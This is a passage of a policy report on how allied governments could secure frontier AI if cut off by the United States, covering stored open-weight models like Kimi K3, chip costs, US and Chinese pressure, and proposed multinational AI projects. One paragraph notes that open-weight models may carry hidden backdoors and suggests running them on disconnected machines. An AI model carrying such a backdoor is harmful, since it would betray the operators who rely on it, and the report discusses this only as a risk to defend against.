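Moonshot also deliberately weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by removing cybersecurity material from its training data. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model solves 81% of the problems in a hard security test, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restriction. The weaker hacking ability makes the model safer to publish but less useful to a cyber agency that has lost access to Mythos 5. An agency with the right data and staff could try to train the skill back in.

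### Running and storing one

Kimi K3's weights are about 1.56 terabytes, far more than fits in one chip's memory, so an operator has to spread the model over many chips with fast connections between them. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a recommended set-up of 64 or more chips. One popular serving program needs at least eight Nvidia GB300s, and several such machines for heavy use.

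Renting 64 chips would cost about $5.6 million a year at $10 per chip per hour, the Carnegie model's assumed rate for new chips. Buying them makes sense for a permanent service. Woodward and Rogoyski put the price of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion. At the same price per chip, $100 million would buy 2,000 to 3,300 chips, enough for 30 to 50 copies of Kimi K3, though a small buyer would probably pay more per chip. That many chips would fit their estimate for a national service, but it is only about 1% of the number Anthropic leased at Colossus 1. They could keep essential services running, but not a whole economy.

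A hospital could run a smaller model on its own server, but the results would be somewhat worse. In a report summarised by Tom's Hardware, the browser maker Mozilla found that the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the best overall. For models that fit on a single chip, the gap was 23 points.

Most users pay a cloud company to run an open-weight model for them. This is cheaper than buying the hardware, but the company can drop the model, and a government can order it to. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves and keep enough chips to run them. Storage costs almost nothing, since 1.56 terabytes of weights fits on an ordinary hard drive, so a government can keep several models it has no immediate plan to use. The developer can't alter or withdraw those copies, but they go out of date, so they suit a ban of weeks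 or months better than one of several years.

The think tank ORF Middle East (2026) notes that developers of open-weight models usually keep their training data and methods secret, so even a buyer that stores the weights can't rule out hidden backdoors. A government can limit the danger by running the model on machines with no outside connection, which it can't do with a service hosted abroad.

### Pressure from Washington and Beijing

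The release of Kimi K3 alarmed the White House, which accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. US officials considered restricting American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe two protests that followed within days. On July 22, a group writing on behalf of 179 start-up founders and companies argued that safeguards should depend on what a model can do and who uses it, not on whether its weights are public. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others said defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for the other side that week.

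*Open Models are the United Front of AI*, a translated Chinese blog post by FuneralAI, reports that more than 270 companies and organisations eventually supported the open-weight side and that no ban followed.

In October, Congress was examining the use of Chinese models at Airbnb and the coding company Cursor, according to the business outlet Inc. Russia. A ban on these models would be costly for some American companies. The head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase says switching to Kimi and GLM models halved the company's spending on AI.

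The July plan and the inquiry in Congress could affect allied governments, though neither was aimed at them. ORF Middle East expects the United States to scrutinise countries that adopt Chinese models widely, as it did with countries that bought telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. In June, American officials were already worried that some of Anthropic's foreign partners were too close to China. A ministry that runs a Chinese model in case it loses access to American ones could therefore make that loss more likely.

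The July 22 letter suggests a way to reduce this risk. It distinguishes between a service that a Chinese company operates and published weights that others run in their own country without any Chinese access. Before buying any chips, an ally could ask Washington to accept this distinction. The ally could also store the Chinese weights for use only in an emergency.

China could also cut off the supply of open-weight models. In April 2026 it ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from Beijing to Singapore. Leicht doubts that China would keep giving models away once other countries depended on them. Woodward and Rogoyski think it might stop if someone used one to attack Chinese interests.

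Inc. Russia also reports that Chinese companies have had to register exports of certain AI technologies, including open-weight models, since October 16. The rule does not apply to weights that were already public. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, so registration has not stopped releases. But it gives Chinese officials a chance to refuse future ones.

Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro requires a separate agreement with any company that offers the model to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year. That could affect a national cloud company that runs the model for hospitals.

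A country that avoids Chinese models altogether has to accept weaker ones. By Raschka's measure, Amazon's open-weight Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier on release, compared with 95 days for China's Kimi K3. A country that has already downloaded either model can keep running it whatever the US and Chinese governments decide, which is a good reason to download the weights of each strong model as it comes out.

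### Leicht's $500 billion project

Stored weights would be a poor fallback if the United States kept its best models from allies for years and those models gave their owners a decisive economic and military advantage. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) argues that allies would then need a frontier developer of their own. Leicht wrote the essay within days of the June order and put the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years.

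Leicht had previously advised against anything like this. In February, Leicht and Ball (2026) had argued in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers could compete, and even lead, in using frontier AI in their governments and economies. *Import Imperatives* went further and warned that a national champion can fail slowly, absorbing money for years while officials believe it is catching up. *The Moonshot* accepts most of this. The main difference is that it takes seriously the possibility that the United States will be too volatile a supplier to rely on. Leicht still prefers access deals and expects nobody to build the project.

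The likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia. Leicht would invite Britain, Japan and South Korea but thinks they depend too much on American security guarantees to join reliably. Member governments would fund and own the project, which would operate like a private AI company. A government that left early would lose its stake.

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
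| Payments to households, regions and industries to keep up political support | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying the useful parts of existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Public supercomputers and rented chips until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity, power stations and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| American coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

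Leicht claims only to have the right order of magnitude, and the biggest item looks reasonable. The chips would need five to six gigawatts, which would cost $200 billion to $240 billion at Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate of $40 billion per gigawatt. Leicht adds a premium because the people running the project would be new to building data centres. The $13 billion electricity estimate seems low. Only $3 billion of it is for buying power, which at $60 a megawatt-hour would run the full set of chips for about a year. Correcting this would not change the total much.

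The more important assumption is that the project needs about as many chips as one leading American developer already plans to add. Leicht thinks this would be enough because the project would have few customers at first and could use most of its chips for research and training. If American developers expand their plans, the project would need more chips. Leicht told Reed (2026) that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the price, bringing it close to $600 billion by December 2026.

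The EU's planned gigafactories make more sense as a fallback than as a way to reach the frontier. Five of them, with 100,000 chips each, would have a sixth of the chips in Leicht's plan and fewer than the 550,000 that Colossus 2 already has. Separate groups of companies would run them, so they might never be used together on one model. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the chips would be imported and that European industry pays about twice the American price for electricity. But half a million chips would be a very large reserve for running existing models.

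### Objections and replies

Leicht told Reed that probably no treasury in the world would happily pay its share today, because the project has no clear customers and the United States could sabotage it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) adds that no coalition of middle powers could match the spending of American companies. Five of those companies expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026.

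Leicht answers that the project has to match only one developer, not the whole American industry. It would cost about $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what those five companies are spending, and Germany has taken on comparable sums in special debt packages. This is a good reply to the claim that allies couldn't afford the project, but it is less convincing about how they would keep it going. Leicht concedes that a frontier model helps for only about three months before it needs a successor, so the project would need large revenues or a permanent subsidy.

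Chips are harder to secure, because the United States could refuse to export them. The quantity is plausible, since 750,000 chips a year is about a ninth of what one analyst expects Nvidia to ship in its next-generation racks in 2027. To keep access to the chips, the allies would threaten to withhold chip-making machines and other supplies, and count on Nvidia to lobby for its customers. Leicht admits that this would use up some of their strongest bargaining tools on a single project. Without Japan and South Korea, the coalition would also have much less to withhold.

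The project would need about 3,000 technical staff and 150 senior researchers, the latter earning $5 million to $8 million a year each. Leicht proposes hiring most of them from American developers, partly because they would bring knowledge of unpublished methods. This will get harder as those companies divide work so that fewer people know the whole process. However, Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017, so more of them may be willing to work elsewhere.

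AI agents now write much of the code at frontier developers, so the project would need agents as well as human researchers. In June, Leicht worried that American companies would refuse to sell their best agents to a rival. This is now slightly less of a concern, because the project could start with an open-weight agent such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 65.7% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. The project would still lack the unreleased agents that American developers use themselves.

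Even if all this went well, Leicht thinks a frontier model would take about two years from launch. Leicht rejects the cheaper option of a "fast-follower", a developer that stays a few months behind, arguing that its models wouldn't help if the United States withheld frontier models and having them was decisive, and that allies could import better models if it didn't withhold them. This argument overlooks temporary cutoffs like the June ban, which lasted 18 days and during which a six-month-old model would have been very useful. *Import Imperatives* similarly suggested that European allies keep a developer such as France's Mistral as a shared fallback.

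guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, praises *The Moonshot* but worries that it could become a case for doing nothing. That would be a mistake, because a national data centre and a set of stored weights cost less than a thousandth of Leicht's project and are useful whether or not anyone builds it.

### A partnership that includes the United States

Allies would have less trouble getting chips if they developed frontier AI jointly with the United States. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a project in which the US government, its allies and leading companies share the cost. It would follow the example of the F-35 fighter aircraft, for which allies contributed money and received different levels of access in return. The partners would order the next generation of chips in advance and train one model as a pilot. If the pilot worked, they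 would build larger clusters and gradually absorb the private projects.

Belfield rates this plan above a purely private or purely American project for legitimacy, safety and resistance to misuse, but last for feasibility. The ratings are personal judgements from September 2024, and one of the main arguments has since weakened. Belfield thought Washington would have a reason to want its allies' money because a frontier project could cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, which the largest companies could perhaps afford only by staking their future on it. American companies are already spending that much each year without allied money.

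The plan would also leave the US government in charge. The computers would be in the United States, American agencies would guard them, and allies would be consulted but would probably have no vote. Another order like the one in June could cut off allies that used the model over the internet.

Belfield also describes a version that would protect allies much better. The project would send the weights to licensed organisations in each member country, which would run the model in secure data centres under outside monitoring. Each ally would have a frontier model on its own territory, but would still depend on the project for the next one.

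In Belfield's account of the Manhattan Project, Britain and Canada gave the United States research and scientists for the atomic bomb, but after the war the United States denied them access to the weapon. Allies funding a joint AI model would therefore be wise to get the transfer of its weights in writing before they pay, rather than rely on goodwill.
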